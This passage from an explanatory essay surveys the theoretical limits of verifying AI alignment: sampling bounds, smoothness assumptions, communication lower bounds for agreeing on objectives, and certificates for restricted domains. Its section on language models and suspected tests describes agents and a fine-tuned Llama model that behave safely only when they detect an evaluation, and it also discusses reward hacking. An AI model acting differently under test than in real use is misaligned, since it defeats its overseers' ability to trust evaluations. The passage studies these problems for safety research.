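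When nobody can measure the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest taking rewards learned by different methods or from different data and grouping them by the distances between them. They expect larger groups to be more likely correct, since several methods reached a similar result. If researchers can interpret one reward in a group, its small distance to the others gives some assurance about them too. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same kind of human judgement, because they may share its mistakes.

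### What a finite sample can establish

Suppose a tester compares two rewards on n steps and finds no difference. The rewards could still differ by any amount on a step the tester didn't check, so only checking every step could establish a uniform bound on the difference.

A smoothness assumption can fill the gaps. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, every point lies within r of a checked one, and the error at checked points is at most η, then the error anywhere is at most

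η + L · r

This rules out the thin spikes in the proofs of Cross and colleagues. In the earlier example, the harmful spike had a slope of about 3,000.

Relying on smoothness requires very many checks when outcomes have many dimensions. Suppose each outcome consists of numbers between 0 and 1, L is 2, and the tester finds no error at any checked outcome. To bound the error by 0.1 everywhere, every possible outcome must be within 0.05 of a checked one in each number. That takes ten checks if outcomes have one number, 1,000 if they have three, and 10 billion if they have ten. The smoothness assumption is also hard to defend for text, where inserting "not" can turn good advice into dangerous advice.

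Random sampling can bound the failure rate without assuming smoothness, though this is a weaker result. If n random cases show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, provided the cases come from the same distribution as real use. After 10,000 cases without a failure, the limit is 0.03%. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that even a very small failure rate causes many failures when people use a system millions of times. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 failures a day.

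Sampling is also slow when dangers are rare. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) constructs two agents whose beliefs differ by a small amount ν, and proves that a certain kind of sampling procedure needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples. In one version, ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so the sampling time grows exponentially.

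Nayebi's construction proves that cases of reward hacking exist, but not that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", as Nayebi concludes. The practical advice is sounder, that testers should concentrate on the situations where a failure would do the most harm. If one state in a million is dangerous, a uniform sample of 10,000 states has about a 1% chance of including it, whereas a tester who knows about the state can add it to the test. But the tester has to know where to look, as Gleave and colleagues did with the Mirage reward.

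### Language models and suspected tests

A language model has no reward function that a tester can look up. Its developers may have trained it on a reward model, but the trained model need not pursue that reward. The token rewards that Li and colleagues compute from log-probabilities describe the model's behaviour in another form. A tester can ask a model which outcomes it prefers, but the preference tests above work only if the answers match what the model would do. In practice, tests of language models rely on observing behaviour.

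A verification test observes a model's behaviour in a finite set of interactions. If two hypotheses about the model's objective predict the same behaviour in all of these interactions but different behaviour elsewhere, every possible test result is equally likely under both. A pass therefore supports a class of hypotheses, some of which may attribute a bad objective to the model (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*).

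The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists, and it also applies to a model that knows nothing about tests. Awareness of testing matters because it undermines random sampling. The 3/n rule requires test cases that resemble real use, and a model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each.

A grid world in the same paper shows how badly the rule can then fail. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and all 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails. After deployment, only half the layouts have them. One hypothetical agent takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. It passes all 1,000 tests, so the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 0.3%, but its failure rate after deployment is about 50%.

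Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, then

V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the amount of information (in nats) that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test. In the bridge example, the guardrails carry about 0.22 nats, so V is at most 0.66, and the actual difference is 0.5. The bound suggests a remedy, which is to make tests resemble real use. But to guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point, I would have to be below 0.00005 nats.

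Language models can learn this kind of conditional behaviour from ordinary fine-tuning. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently without a clear signal. This shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't show that one would arise by accident. There is some evidence that a milder effect can arise without direct training. Großmann describes an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after fine-tuning on texts about evaluation procedures.

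### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

People usually have more than one objective, and Nayebi studies how much communication agreement on all of them takes. There are M objectives, each of which scores states from 0 to 1, and N agents, some of them human, who start with different beliefs and information. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with high probability. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method needs at least on the order of

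M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, however much computing power the agents have.

By this formula, the minimum grows slowly as precision increases. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it, while going from ten objectives to 1,000 multiplies it by 100, and doubling the number of agents multiplies it by four. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of values rather than trying to encode all of them. The minimum is modest for one person, one AI and a few dozen objectives, but it becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows as fast as the number of states in a large world.

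Nayebi also gives procedures that reach agreement. For perfectly rational agents, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of states, among other terms. For agents with limited computing power, the time can grow exponentially with the number of states. In one example with two agents, a single objective and very loose tolerances, the estimated number of steps far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This estimate is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that real agents would need that many steps.

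The lower bound applies to reaching agreement, while a test only has to detect disagreement, which may take less communication. The agents could also agree and all be wrong, for example if they all expect a high score from the same disastrous plan.

### Certificates for restricted domains

The impossibility results concern guarantees for arbitrary systems or unlimited situations. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as safe only if it behaves safely on every input, so one failure outside the tested region makes a certificate false, but accepts that an algorithm can decide whether a single, fixed, finite system is safe, although the computation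 may be too long to carry out. Großmann, who argues that general guarantees are unattainable, also grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

Restricting the domain can turn a finite test into a proof. If the delivery robot works only at its four corners and meets the assumptions of Brown and colleagues, two answers are enough to determine whether it is aligned there. If a software agent can take only 500 approved actions in a fixed setting, checking the value it assigns to each one establishes a uniform bound without assuming smoothness. For language models, Santos-Grueiro says behavioural tests can still find specific failures and show how well a model complies within the tested conditions.

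*Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to more complex systems by combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Großmann objects that an accurate model of the world is a strong assumption in an open environment. This seriously limits where such certificates apply, but people can at least monitor whether a stated assumption holds. For example, if a certificate for the automated driver covers crash risks from 5% to 25%, operators can keep the car off the road when the risk is higher.

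A certificate also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Developers who retrain a model can repeat the test before releasing it. An agent that rewrites itself is harder to certify. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no general algorithm can decide in advance whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification, so the agent's operators would have to stop it after each change and test it again.
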